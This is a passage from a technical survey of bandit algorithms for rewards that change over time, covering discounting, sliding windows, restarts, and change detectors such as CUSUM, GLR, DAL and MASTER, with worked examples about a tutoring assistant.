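A taste may also wander without a direction. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy measurements, is designed for this case. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) applies it to a bandit in which the mean reward of every option follows a random walk. Let ρ² be the variance of one step of the walk, σ² the variance of the noise in a rating, and u the variance of the learner's current estimate. After each rating of an option, the filter computes

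gain = (u + ρ²) / (u + ρ² + σ²)

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (rating − old estimate)

new u = (1 − gain) × (u + ρ²)

The filter's gain is the weight it gives the newest rating. The gain starts high, while the estimate is still uncertain, and settles at a constant value if ratings keep coming. From then on, each update multiplies the weights of all earlier ratings by 1 − gain, so the filter is a discounted average with γ = 1 − gain. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) proves this equivalence.

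The discount factor follows from the ratio of drift to noise, q = ρ²/σ². If u no longer changes, the equations reduce to gain² + q × gain − q = 0, with the solution

γ = 1 − (√(q² + 4q) − q) / 2

When drift is slow compared with noise, the gain is close to √q, and the memory is about σ/ρ labels. For ρ = 0.01 and σ = 0.3, the exact formula gives γ = 0.967 and a memory of about 30 labels. The steady drift of 0.001 per label gives nearly the same memory, although each random step is typically ten times as large, because random steps mostly cancel out while steady drift accumulates. A developer who doesn't know q can estimate the discount from past data. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (Donker van Heel and Shephard, 2025) does this for a broad family of exponentially weighted estimates.

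The two methods differ in how they treat options the learner has not tried recently. The Kalman filter keeps the old estimate and adds ρ² to its variance in each round. In the example, after 100 rounds without a trial, the next rating gets a weight of 13% instead of the usual 3%. D-UCB with the same γ has by then discounted the old ratings so heavily that the next one gets about half the weight. If the random-walk model is right, D-UCB discards useful evidence about these options.

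But the filter needs two parameters, ρ and σ, while D-UCB needs only γ. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes Kalman-filter bandits as performing very well under both drift and sudden changes, but as somewhat sensitive to these parameters. When the changes were clear-cut, Adapt-EvE, which tests for changes, did better.

### Windowed and discounted Thompson sampling

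Thompson sampling can also be made to discount or drop old data. Fiandri and colleagues analysed a windowed version for yes-or-no ratings. For each option, the learner draws a random number from the Beta(a + 1, b + 1) distribution, where a and b are the option's likes and dislikes in the last w rounds. It then plays the option with the highest draw. An option with few ratings in the window has a wide distribution, so it occasionally gets a high draw and is tried again.

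Their bound doesn't assume any particular kind of change. It counts a round as lost when recent data cannot reliably identify the best option, because that option's lowest mean reward in the last w rounds was no higher than some rival's highest. In the remaining rounds, the loss from estimation is of order T log w / (w × gap²), much as for SW-UCB. When the concise style sinks slowly below the step-by-step style, about w rounds are lost because the window still contains rounds in which concise answers were better. A sudden drop also causes about w lost rounds. The slow decline is harder to handle because the gap is tiny near the crossing, so the analysis counts more rounds as lost.

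Fiandri and colleagues also corrected mistakes in an earlier proof for this method. For abrupt changes, they report a regret of order √(ST) log T for discounted Thompson sampling, the same order as for D-UCB.

### Restarting on a schedule

A learner can delete all its ratings at regular intervals instead of letting old ones expire one at a time. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi's method, Rexp3, divides the horizon into batches of equal length and runs a new copy of the Exp3 algorithm in each. Exp3 keeps a weight for every option and chooses at random, mostly in proportion to the weights but with a small share of choices spread evenly. After each round, it divides the reward by the probability with which it had chosen the option, and raises that option's weight accordingly. The division compensates for how rarely Exp3 observes options with low weights.

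Exp3 suits this purpose because its guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards, including one that changes in the middle of a batch. In a batch of m rounds, it loses about √m against the best single option of that batch. That option may itself fall short of the best option of each moment, but by no more per round than about twice the variation within the batch. Added up over all batches, and without constants, the loss is

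T/√m + m × V

The best batch length is therefore of order (T/V)^(2/3), and the loss is of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3), which matches the lower bound for a variation budget apart from a small factor that depends on the number of options. With K options, Besbes and colleagues set the batch length m to (K log K)^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3). For two options, 10,000 rounds and V = 1, Rexp3 restarts every 518 rounds and makes 4% of its choices uniformly at random.

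They tested Rexp3 on two options whose rewards followed opposite sine waves with V = 3, averaging 20,000 runs for each horizon. Regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted exponent of 0.67. The match was worse when V grew with the horizon. For V proportional to √T, the fitted exponent was 0.92, compared with a predicted 0.83. Horizons of up to 40,000 rounds are probably too short for the theoretical rate to show.

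Scheduled restarts are easy to add to other learners because they require no change to the algorithm inside the batch. *Nonparametric Learning and Earning with One-Point Feedback under Nonstationarity* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses them for a seller who adjusts prices while demand shifts and sees only the revenue from the price just posted. The restart interval here also depends on a known budget, set for how far the best price moves. The drawback is that each restart discards everything learned so far, even if the last change was long ago.

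### Rewards that depend on features

So far, a rating of one option has told the learner nothing about the others. That is unrealistic for an assistant whose answers are new every time. A linear bandit describes each answer by d features, such as its length, its formality and the number of examples in it, and assumes that the mean reward is a weighted sum of them:

reward = x · θ(t) + noise

Here x is the list of features and θ(t) holds the student's weights in round t. If she becomes impatient with long answers, the weight for length falls, and a few ratings of long answers of any style are enough to reveal the drop. The path length P measures change as the total distance that θ moves over the horizon.

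*Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments* (Russac, Vernade and Cappé, 2019) applied discounting to this model. Its method, D-LinUCB, fits the model's weights by least squares, multiplying the squared error for a rating from k rounds ago by γ^k. It then picks the answer with the highest total of predicted reward and a bonus, which is large for answers whose combination of features has rarely been tried recently. Cheung and colleagues had already built a sliding-window version, and *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed that restarting an ordinary linear bandit at fixed intervals gives the same guarantee. The sliding-window version has to store the last w observations, while the other two methods need only running totals.

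That guarantee was originally of order P^(1/3)T^(2/3), the best possible rate, but the proof was wrong. Touati and Vincent (2020), in *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes*, traced the error to the first of these papers, by Cheung and colleagues, from which three others had copied it. The faulty step bounds how much an old change in θ can distort the current estimate. With a single feature, the distortion is the change multiplied by the fraction of the data that predates it, so it can't exceed the change itself. The proof assumed a similar limit for several features. Touati and Vincent gave counterexamples, and their repair multiplies the drift term by a factor of order √(dw).

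For a fixed number of features, the original analysis had regret of order T/√w from noise and wP from drift. Balancing the two gives a window of w = (T/P)^(2/3). With the extra factor, the drift term becomes w^(3/2)P, so the best window is √(T/P) and the regret is of order P^(1/4)T^(3/4). For a million rounds and P = 1, the upper bound on regret rises from 10,000 to about 32,000, and the recommended window shrinks from 10,000 rounds to 1,000. The algorithms are unchanged. Zhao and colleagues arrived at the same rate, and neither correction shows that the methods actually incur this much regret.

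More recent work simplifies the discounted method and extends it. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs*, found that much of D-LinUCB's complexity came from imitating the analysis of windows. Their version maintains one d × d matrix instead of two and achieves a regret of order d^(3/4)P^(1/4)T^(3/4) with

γ = 1 − √(P/(dT))

With ten features, a million rounds and P = 1, the memory is about 3,200 rounds. The analysis also covers rewards that are a curved function of the weighted sum, for example when the student gives only a thumbs up or down and the sum determines the probability of each. The previous guarantee for discounted methods under drift in this setting was of order P^(1/5)T^(4/5), and the new one has the same exponents as in the linear case.

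For abrupt changes in a class of models that includes thumbs-up-or-down feedback, Wang and colleagues prove a rate of S^(1/3)T^(2/3). This is worse than SW-UCB's √(ST) mostly because the SW-UCB rate assumes a fixed gap. If the gap can be arbitrarily small, SW-UCB may lose √w in every window of length w, and balancing T/√w against wS gives S^(1/3)T^(2/3) for SW-UCB as well.

*Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, July 2026) recovers the P^(1/3)T^(2/3) rate when the available answers differ from round to round, which is the case that matters most to an assistant. Earlier proofs of this rate required a fixed set of answers or a special geometric arrangement of the features. The method restarts at fixed intervals and, within each block, treats θ as constant and the drift as an error in the model. Some linear bandit algorithms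 tolerate such errors without needing their size as an input. Their regret in a block of m rounds is about √m plus m times the error, and summing over the blocks again gives T/√m + mP.

The theorem requires that the learner know P and that θ follow a path fixed before the interaction begins, so it doesn't cover a student whose taste changes in response to the answers she gets.

### One memory length for everything

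Every formula in this section for a window, discount factor or restart interval contains S, V, P or some other measure of drift that the developer would have to know in advance. A wrong guess can make the resulting guarantee useless. For example, SW-UCB's window of 429 rounds is meant for two changes in 10,000 rounds, and with 24 changes the stale-data term alone exceeds 10,000. For restarts, where the regret bound is T/√m + mV, underestimating V does more harm than overestimating it. If V is eight times the assumed value, the bound is 2.25 times what the right interval would have given, whereas if V is an eighth of the assumed value, the bound is only 12.5% too high. It therefore seems better to forget too fast than too slowly when the amount of drift is uncertain.

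Even a well-chosen forgetting rate applies to everything the learner knows. A student may change her mind about answer length every few weeks but always dislike wrong answers. D-LinUCB discounts the evidence for both preferences at the same rate, so it has to keep relearning that she dislikes errors. A Kalman filter can give each option its own drift rate, but this adds parameters to set. The problem is more serious for neural reward models and has led to methods that forget selectively.

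These methods also discard old ratings at a fixed pace. In Garivier and Moulines's first simulation, SW-UCB and D-UCB discarded ratings as quickly during the last 5,000 rounds, when nothing changed, as they did around the two changes.

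## Detecting a change and starting again

A learner can keep every rating until there is evidence that the reward function has changed, and only then delete the old ratings and start again, instead of forgetting at a fixed pace. Such a method has three parts: a detector that tests each option's ratings for a change, forced exploration that supplies ratings of neglected options, and a restart that clears the learner's memory. Liu, Lee and Shroff (2017) explain in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* that if the rewards stay the same for a while after a restart, an ordinary bandit algorithm can settle on the best option and explore less and less, whereas SW-UCB keeps exploring at the same rate.

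### CUSUM

CUSUM (short for cumulative sum) dates from 1954 and is the oldest of the common detectors. In Liu and colleagues' version, the first M ratings of an option set a baseline. For each later rating, the detector takes the amount by which the rating falls below the baseline, subtracts a small tolerance ε, and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero whenever it would go negative. A second total tracks increases in the same way, and the detector raises an alarm when either total passes a threshold h. Suppose the baseline is 0.7, ε is 0.05 and h is 5. While nothing changes, the total tends to fall by 0.05 per rating and stays near zero. If the student's average rating drops to 0.4, the total rises by about 0.25 per rating and reaches the threshold after about 20 ratings. A drop of less than 0.05 gives the total no upward trend, so the developer has to know roughly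 how small a change can be. Liu and colleagues assume that every change is at least 3ε.

A fixed threshold also makes a false alarm practically certain over a long enough horizon, because CUSUM's average time to a false alarm is finite. Huang and Veeravalli (2025) point this out in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* and propose a threshold that rises with the logarithm of the number of ratings.

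### The generalized likelihood ratio test

The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test needs no minimum size of change. After each new rating, it considers every way of splitting an option's n ratings into an earlier and a later part. For a split after the first k ratings, it computes

GLR(k) = k × (m₁ − m)² / (2σ²) + (n − k) × (m₂ − m)² / (2σ²)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average ratings before and after the split, m is the average of all n ratings, and σ is the noise in a single rating. The result measures how much better two separate averages explain the ratings than a single one does. The test raises an alarm if GLR(k) reaches

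log(n^(3/2) / δ)

for any k. Here δ is the target probability of a false alarm. The factor n^(3/2) raises the threshold as ratings accumulate, because a longer history gives chance more opportunities to produce a convincing split. For yes-or-no ratings, a version of the test replaces the squared differences with the corresponding formula for probabilities.

To see how many labels this takes, it helps to rewrite the statistic. With a labels from before a change and b labels from after it, the split at the change gives

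GLR = (a × b / (a + b)) × (m₁ − m₂)² / (2σ²)

If there are far more old labels than new ones, the first factor is close to b. The number of new labels needed is then about

b = 2σ² × threshold / shift²

A thumbs-up-or-down rating has noise σ = 0.5 when both are equally likely. With δ = 1/√T, a horizon of T = 50,000 rounds and about 10,000 labels in the history, the threshold is about 19. Detecting a shift of 0.2 then takes about 240 new labels. Detecting a shift of 0.05, which is a quarter of the size, takes about 3,800, or 16 times as many.

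A limited supply of old labels makes small shifts harder still to notice:

| Labels before the change | New labels to notice a shift of 0.2 | New labels to notice a shift of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 250 | no number is enough |
| 10,000 | about 250 | about 6,700 |

The top-right entry arises because a × b / (a + b) can never exceed a. With 1,000 old labels, the statistic for a shift of 0.05 levels off at about 5, well below the threshold, so only noise would set off the alarm. Those labels don't give a precise enough estimate of the old average to distinguish it from the new one.

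These are average-case figures for the threshold experimenters use in practice. Huang and Veeravalli proved a false-alarm guarantee for a threshold about four times as high. At that threshold, their theorem guarantees timely detection of a shift of 0.2 if there are about 8,300 labels before the change and another 8,300 after it. For a shift of 0.05, the guarantee requires about 133,000 labels on each side, which is more than the whole horizon. They also proved a lower bound for long horizons. With normally distributed noise, even a detector that knows both distributions in advance needs about (σ²/shift²) × log(T/δ) labels, or about 100 for a shift of 0.2 and 1,600 for a shift of 0.05. A better test could therefore cut the label counts in practice by perhaps a factor of two or three, but they would still grow in proportion to 1/shift² as the shift gets smaller.

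### Probing options that are not in use

Converting a label count into a delay in rounds requires knowing how often the learner tries the option. The learner gets a label every round for the style it uses constantly. If the student's rating of concise answers fell by 0.5 after 10,000 rounds, the GLR test would detect the drop within about 40 rounds.

Now suppose that concise answers stay at 0.7 and her rating of Socratic ones rises from 0.4 to 0.9. The tutor gives a Socratic answer once every 50 rounds as a scheduled probe. After 10,000 rounds it has 200 old labels and needs about 32 new ones to detect the change, which take 1,600 rounds to collect. During that time it loses 0.2 per round, or 320 in total. If the tutor had probed once every 200 rounds, it would have only 50 old labels and would need about 48 new ones. The delay would be about 9,600 rounds and the loss about 1,900. Probing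 a quarter as often makes the delay six times as long because the detector also has fewer old labels to compare with and so needs more new ones. In return, the sparser schedule reduces the loss from probing over the first 10,000 rounds by only 45, from 60 to 15.

The earlier calculation of the best probing rate assumed that one label is enough to detect a change. If detection takes n labels, the loss from probing in a fraction p of rounds becomes pT + nS/p, which is smallest at p = √(nS/T). With two changes in 50,000 rounds, the best rate is about one probe every 28 rounds if n = 32, compared with one every 158 rounds if n = 1.

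Leaving the probes to an algorithm such as UCB doesn't work in the long run, because it tries an inferior option less and less often. If a detector needs about log T labels of that option, collecting them may take time proportional to T, as Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues note in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025).

Some kinds of change make forced exploration unnecessary. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) describes two cases from earlier work. If all options change substantially at the same moment, the change can be detected from the ratings of the option in use. If rewards can only fall, a neglected option cannot have improved unnoticed. A student who becomes impatient overnight with every style of answer is therefore much easier to track than one who starts to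 like a style she never sees.

### From CUSUM-UCB to GLR-klUCB

Liu and colleagues combined CUSUM with UCB in a method called CUSUM-UCB. It runs one detector per option and, in a fraction α of rounds, picks an option at random. An alarm deletes only the ratings of the option concerned. With K options, they proved that the expected number of rounds in which the learner plays a given inferior option is at most about

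(S + F) × 4 log T / gap² + S × D + αT/K

where F is the expected number of false alarms and D the mean detection delay, and a few small constants are left out. Each restart, justified or not, makes the learner compare the options afresh. The second term covers the time between changes and alarms, and the third is the cost of forced exploration. With the right settings, total regret is of order √(ST log(T/S)), but finding those settings requires knowledge of S and of the smallest change.

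*Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (2018) introduced M-UCB, which has a simpler detector. It takes an option's last w ratings and raises an alarm if the averages of the two halves differ by more than a threshold. After an alarm, it clears the ratings of all options. The length of the window limits how small a change the test can detect. With 200 ratings and noise of 0.5, the difference between the halves varies by about 0.07 by chance, so a threshold low enough to catch a shift of 0.05 would cause frequent false alarms.

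GLR-klUCB, by Besson and colleagues, combines the GLR test with klUCB, a version of UCB with tighter confidence bounds. Because it uses the GLR test, it doesn't need to be given w or the size of the smallest change. It doesn't need S either, because it sets its rate of forced exploration from the number of alarms so far. For the variant that clears all options' ratings after an alarm, Besson and colleagues proved a regret bound of order √(KST log T) divided by the square of the smallest change. This bound is near-optimal if all changes are large, but it is 16 times larger if the smallest change is 0.05 instead of 0.2. The variant that clears only the affected option's ratings has a slightly weaker guarantee but did about as well in their simulations.

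Huang and colleagues then separated the parts, so that a developer can combine any suitable detector with any good bandit algorithm. The detector may use all ratings, but the bandit algorithm does not see the forced ones, which lets its existing regret guarantee carry over unchanged. They compared the methods in simulations with five options, 100,000 rounds and changes of between 0.1 and 0.4 at random times. The table gives average regret over 2,000 runs, by the average number of rounds between changes:

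| Method | 32 rounds | 316 rounds | 10,200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB without a detector | 17,044 | 13,877 | 7,563 |
| CUSUM with klUCB | 23,309 | 14,294 | 4,455 |
| M-UCB's detector with klUCB | 23,635 | 12,343 | 3,513 |
| GLR-klUCB | 13,334 | 6,225 | 976 |
| Modular version of GLR with klUCB | 13,247 | 6,191 | 972 |

The GLR methods had far lower regret than the two older detectors, even though the older ones had information about the changes that the GLR methods did not use. When changes came every 32 rounds, both older methods did worse than UCB without a detector.

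### Detection Augmented Learning

*DAL* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended the modular design to rewards that depend on features. An assistant may have thousands of possible answers and can't probe them all, so Detection Augmented Learning (DAL) probes a small covering set, chosen so that any relevant change alters the mean reward of at least one member. If the reward is a weighted sum of ten features, ten answers with linearly independent feature vectors are enough, because any change in the weights alters the mean reward of at least one of them. If nothing is known about how rewards relate to features, DAL has to probe every option separately in every kind of situation.

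With N answers in the covering set, DAL works as follows:

1. Play each of the N probes once and add its reward to that probe's history.
2. Let an ordinary bandit algorithm choose for the rest of the cycle, which lasts N/α rounds in total. Then begin the next cycle.
3. After each probe, run the GLR test on its history.
4. If the test raises an alarm, delete all histories, restart the bandit algorithm and increase α.

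For problems where the situation does not vary, the exploration rate after k − 1 restarts is

α = √(kN) / (2√T log² T)

An extension from October 2026, *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* by Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, states the regret bound in its most general form. If the bandit algorithm has regret R(n) over n rounds without changes, DAL's regret is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

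(S + 1) × R(T/(S + 1)) + √(N(S + 1)T)

The first term is the regret the algorithm would have if it were told when to restart, and the second is the regret from probing for changes and detecting them late. For a linear bandit with d features, the total is d√((S+1)T). The same rate holds for thumbs-up-or-down feedback, while the discounted method of Wang and colleagues has a guarantee of order S^(1/3)T^(2/3) for that feedback.

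The theorem requires every change to shift the mean reward of at least one probe by some minimum amount, although DAL doesn't need that amount as an input. It also requires changes to be far enough apart for the detector to collect the labels it needs before and after each one. This second condition is very demanding. With ten probes and 50,000 rounds, the formula gives α of about 0.00006 and a first cycle of about 166,000 rounds, so DAL would play each probe once after a restart and never reach the second cycle. Because the condition requires several cycles before the first change, the theorem doesn't cover any linear problem that changes within this horizon.

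DAL still works at such horizons because its implementation differs from the theorem. The theorem relies on scheduled probes to detect changes, but when the number of options is finite, Gerogiannis and colleagues also run the detector on rewards from options that the bandit algorithm itself chose. In their linear experiments, nearly all the evidence of change must have come from the bandit algorithm's own exploration.

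### How DAL performed

In their synthetic experiments, Gerogiannis and colleagues used 100 options with ten features each and ran 15 trials of 50,000 rounds per setting. They tested five kinds of reward model, from linear rewards to yes-or-no rewards that depend on the situation. Changes came at random, on average every 76, 660 or 5,700 rounds, with no minimum spacing. In another test, the reward function moved in a straight line from one random setting to another over all 50,000 rounds.

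The baselines included discounting, sliding windows, scheduled restarts and three methods that don't need the amount of change as an input, including MASTER, which checks for violations of a regret bound. DAL had the lowest regret in every synthetic test, including the one with steady drift. A second detector, which adds up the evidence from all splits instead of using only the split with the strongest evidence, did slightly better than the GLR test.

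Gerogiannis and colleagues also tested DAL on nine real datasets: processor settings, two sets of stock prices, outcomes of COVID-19 treatments, two logs of clicks on Yahoo news, two advertising datasets and power-plant sensors. They report that DAL beat all the baselines on each. The October extension more cautiously describes DAL's curves as the lowest or closely overlapping with those of the leading methods.

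The news clicks are the closest of these to a record of changing tastes, but the way one of the two logs was prepared favours a change detector. For that log, Gerogiannis and colleagues averaged click rates over half-day periods, smoothed out deviations below 0.005 and removed articles that stayed the best for too long. In one advertising dataset, they inserted the changes themselves. The results are good evidence that DAL copes with many types of reward, but weaker evidence about how people's preferences change in unprocessed data.

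### Learning where to probe

DAL's scheduled probes cycle through the covering set in a fixed order, even if one of them already shows signs of a change. In the October extension, Gerogiannis and colleagues let a second bandit algorithm choose some of the probes. Its reward is the evidence of change, measured as a probe's GLR statistic divided by its number of observations. Each probe's index combines this evidence with a bonus that favours probes whose evidence still fluctuates. In a block of 15 probing rounds with ten probes, the first ten rounds cover every probe once and the other five go to whichever probe has the highest index.

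They compared the two schemes on linear rewards with rare changes, and this time the detector used only the scheduled probes:

| Horizon | Regret, fixed order | Regret, learned order |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 3,055 | 3,083 |
| 200,000 | 8,176 | 7,775 |
| 500,000 | 13,975 | 12,251 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,989 | 18,320 |

At the longest horizon, learned probing cut the mean detection delay from 7,482 to 3,288 rounds and raised the number of detected changes from 13.1 to 13.9 out of 15.7. At 50,000 rounds, it also shortened the delay, from 1,624 to 1,030 rounds, but did not reduce regret. Each figure is an average over only 10 or 15 runs. The gain seems to depend on having enough rounds between changes for repeated probing to help.

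### Drift without jumps

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DAL, which waits for abrupt changes, on a reward function that never stops moving. The function was linear in five features, and its weights followed a random walk, moving in every round by a random step of at most a given radius. DAL had lower regret than WeightUCB, the discounted method of Wang and colleagues, when the steps were small, but higher regret when they were large.

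Their explanation is that a very small step is indistinguishable from noise in the ratings. A slowly drifting reward function looks constant over the period that matters to the learner, and DAL restarts once the accumulated shift becomes noticeable. When the steps are large, the bandit algorithm's estimates go out of date before the detector has enough evidence to restart.

The October extension repeated the test with three reward models and 30 runs per point, and gave WeightUCB the true amount of variation in each run. With linear rewards, WeightUCB overtook DAL at a radius of about 0.1. With yes-or-no rewards, where the weights had three times the range, it overtook DAL at a radius of about 1. In the third model, which passes the weighted sum through an S-shaped curve and adds noise, WeightUCB never caught up, though it came within 3–4%. At the smallest radii, its regret was 7.3 times DAL's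 in that model and 3.4 times with yes-or-no rewards.

The crossover for linear rewards occurs at a very fast drift. With five features and steps of up to 0.1, a random walk typically covers a distance of 1, the maximum length of the weight vector, in about 140 rounds. A student whose preferences drifted that fast would have very different tastes after 140 questions. Most real preferences surely drift more slowly per rating, and DAL did better in that range. Some of its advantage there may come from WeightUCB's settings, which follow from a worst-case bound and may make it explore more than a slow drift requires.

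If the mean rating of an option in constant use falls steadily by s per label, then in a history of n labels that starts with the decline, the averages of the two halves differ by sn/2, and the GLR statistic is s²n³/(32σ²). For the earlier example of a decline of 0.001 per round with noise of 0.3, the statistic reaches the threshold after about 340 labels, whereas the best sliding window held 56. Both numbers grow at nearly the same rate as the drift slows, so the detector behaves like a restart schedule that adjusts to the speed of the drift but is always about six times too slow. By the time of the alarm, the mean has fallen by 0.34 and the average of all labels since the last restart lags by 0.17, compared with 0.03 for the window. This lag matters only if another option has overtaken the declining one in the meantime.

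M-UCB's detector can miss a slow change indefinitely because it compares only the two halves of a recent window. If the mean falls by 0.0001 per label, the halves of a 200-label window differ by only 0.01, however far the taste has moved since the last restart. The GLR test compares the latest labels with the whole history, so it eventually detects the decline.

DAL does not yet have a regret guarantee under drift. The ICML paper calls such guarantees for detection-based methods unexplored, and the October extension still lists a regret analysis for drifting rewards as future work. Its regret theorem does not apply to drifting rewards, because it relies on a detection delay that holds only when rewards are constant before and after a change.

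### False alarms and missed changes

A false alarm makes the learner repeat work it has already done. After a restart, UCB1 usually gives about 77 Socratic answers over the next 1,000 rounds, which reduces the tutor's total reward by about 23. If the detector misses an improvement in the Socratic style, the tutor loses 0.2 per round, or 200 over 1,000 rounds, and the loss continues until something triggers a restart. A false alarm also deletes the old labels that the detector would have used to detect the next change.

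Missed changes therefore look like the greater danger, but guarding against false alarms takes relatively few extra labels. At a horizon of 50,000, lowering δ from 1/√T to 1/T makes false alarms about 220 times rarer. It also raises the threshold from about 19 to about 25, so the detector needs 28% more labels. Huang and colleagues nevertheless used 1/√T in their experiments because the stricter levels in their theorem proved too conservative in practice.

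Their simulations also show that a higher detection rate need not mean lower regret. When changes came every 10,200 rounds on average, the GLR test detected 8.5 of 9.6 changes with UCB and 7.7 with klUCB. But regret was about twice as high with UCB (2,030 compared with 972) because UCB explores more between changes. It is also hard to show that scheduled probes reduce regret. In a test with ten million rounds, regret averaged 20,729 with forced exploration and 22,260 without it. Huang and colleagues take this as confirmation that forced exploration helps, but with 20 runs and standard deviations of 3,531 and 6,533, the difference could easily be due to chance.

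When changes came every 32 rounds, the detectors caught only 2–5.7% of them and missed between 17 and 54 in a row before the next detection. No detector could collect enough labels between changes. The methods still had lower regret than UCB without a detector, which suggests that an occasional restart helps even if the learner misses most changes.

Small changes can lead to a larger total loss than big ones because they take longer to detect. If a shift of 0.2 makes the wrong option look best, the learner loses 0.2 per round for about 240 rounds before the GLR test detects the change, or 48 in total. With a shift of 0.05, the learner loses less per round, but detection takes about 3,800 rounds, so the total loss is about 190. The total loss before detection is proportional to 1/shift, provided that the change lasts long enough to be detected.

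The detector may never detect a small change that doesn't last. Suppose the student's liking for step-by-step answers rises by 0.05, falls back after 1,000 ratings, and then keeps rising and falling every 1,000 ratings. Each change is too small to detect before the next one cancels it, so the GLR statistic stays below its threshold. The tutor can lose up to 0.05 in every round that it shows the wrong style. Five such changes in the same direction would add up to a shift of 0.25, which the test would detect.

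## Adapting when the amount of drift is unknown

Developers rarely know S or V in advance. DAL is prior-free, meaning it works without them, but its guarantee holds only if changes are large enough and far enough apart. Other prior-free methods are designed to keep regret near the optimal rates under any amount of drift, without such conditions.

### Letting a second bandit choose the window

Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu treated the choice of window length as a separate bandit problem. Their method divides the horizon into blocks of H rounds. At the start of each block, a second bandit algorithm picks a window length from a short list, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to H. A new sliding-window learner uses that window for the whole block, and its total reward is the second bandit's feedback on that window length.

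This adds regret in two ways. The second bandit makes T/H choices, each affecting up to H units of reward, so its regret against the best window on the list is about H × √(T/H) = √(HT). Each new learner also starts without any ratings, which adds about √H regret per block, or T/√H in total, even if preferences never change. Both amounts equal T^(3/4) when H = √T. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) lists T^(3/4) as the method's extra regret.

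For a million rounds, the blocks last 1,000 rounds and the extra regret is about 32,000. A learner that knew V to be 1 could achieve regret on the order of 10,000. The extra regret, T^(3/4), is larger than the V^(1/3)T^(2/3) term until V exceeds T^(1/4), or about 32 in this example.

The second bandit's guarantee also compares it only with the best single window. If a student's tastes change every week in one term and not at all in the next, the method needs a short window in the first term and a long one in the second, and the guarantee doesn't bound how much worse it does than that.

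### AdSwitch

*Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2021) credits Auer, Gajane and Ortner's AdSwitch as the first method to guarantee regret of order √(ST), up to logarithmic factors, without knowing S. AdSwitch drops an option once the ratings show it to be inferior, but returns to it at random times in case it has improved. Small improvements take many trials to confirm, and the size of the next improvement can't be known in advance, so AdSwitch schedules separate checks for improvements of different sizes.

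Ignoring constants and logarithms, a check for an improvement of size ε takes 1/ε² trials, and AdSwitch starts such a check with probability ε/√T in each round. For a horizon of 50,000 rounds, this gives:

| Size of improvement | Trials per check | Rounds between checks | Loss from all checks | Loss before the next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 1,100 | 220 | 220 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 4,500 | 220 | 220 |

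All four losses equal √T. A small improvement goes unchecked for longer, but the learner loses less per round in the meantime. The fourth column assumes that the learner loses about ε on each trial, which is roughly right because AdSwitch skips checks for improvements much smaller than an option's known shortfall. For example, an option that is 0.3 worse than the best one would not become the best by improving by 0.05.

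AdSwitch checks more often as restarts accumulate, so it does not need to know S in advance. It performs less well in practice than its guarantee might suggest, and Gerogiannis and colleagues report that GLR-klUCB significantly outperforms it.

### MASTER's copies at several time scales

AdSwitch works only for a list of separate options. Wei and Luo designed a wrapper, MASTER, to adapt almost any learner to an unknown amount of drift, including learners for rewards that depend on features. MASTER requires the learner to produce an optimistic estimate in each round, as UCB1 does with its highest index. While the reward function is fixed, this estimate should be at least as high as the best mean reward available. The estimates should also exceed the rewards received by no more than ρ(t) on average over t rounds. For most learners, ρ(t) shrinks in proportion to 1/√t.

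MASTER looks for violations of these two properties. It works as follows:

1. Play in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on.
2. At the start of a block of b rounds, divide it into slots of every length that is a power of two, up to b. For each slot of m rounds, schedule a new copy of the learner with probability ρ(b)/ρ(m), which is √(m/b) if ρ shrinks as 1/√t.
3. In each round, let the shortest copy scheduled for that round choose an option and learn from the reward. Pause all the others.
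4. After each round, run two tests. If either one fails, delete everything and go back to a block of one round.

Wei and Luo illustrate the schedule with a block of 16 rounds:

| Length of copy | Slots | Chance per slot | Expected copies | Copies in the illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 71% | 1.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 35% | 2.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 16 | 25% | 4 | 5 |

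The longest copy plays the first round, pauses for eight rounds while shorter copies play, resumes where it left off for three rounds and then pauses again. Short copies are meant to reveal large changes quickly, and they take priority so that a long copy cannot delay this. Long copies can reveal smaller changes because they run long enough to average out the noise.

Let U be the lowest optimistic estimate so far in the block. The tests are:

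- **Test 1**, when a copy of m rounds ends: fail if the average reward during its slot exceeds U by at least 9ρ̂(m).
- **Test 2**, after every round: fail if the optimistic estimates since the start of the block exceed the rewards by at least 3ρ̂(t) on average, where t is the number of rounds since then.

Here ρ̂(t) = 6(log₂ T + 1) × log(T/δ) × ρ(t), and δ is the permitted probability of error.

Test 1 is for detecting improvements. Suppose that the student rates concise answers 0.7 and that her rating of Socratic ones rises from 0.4 to 0.9. The longest copy almost always gives concise answers, and its estimate of about 0.7 matches the ratings it gets, so Test 2 doesn't detect the change. A new copy has no record of the old Socratic ratings, so it tries both styles, settles on the Socratic one and averages close to 0.9, well above U. Test 2 is for detecting declines. If the student's rating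 of concise answers drops to 0.2, the estimates stay near 0.7 for a while, far above the rewards.

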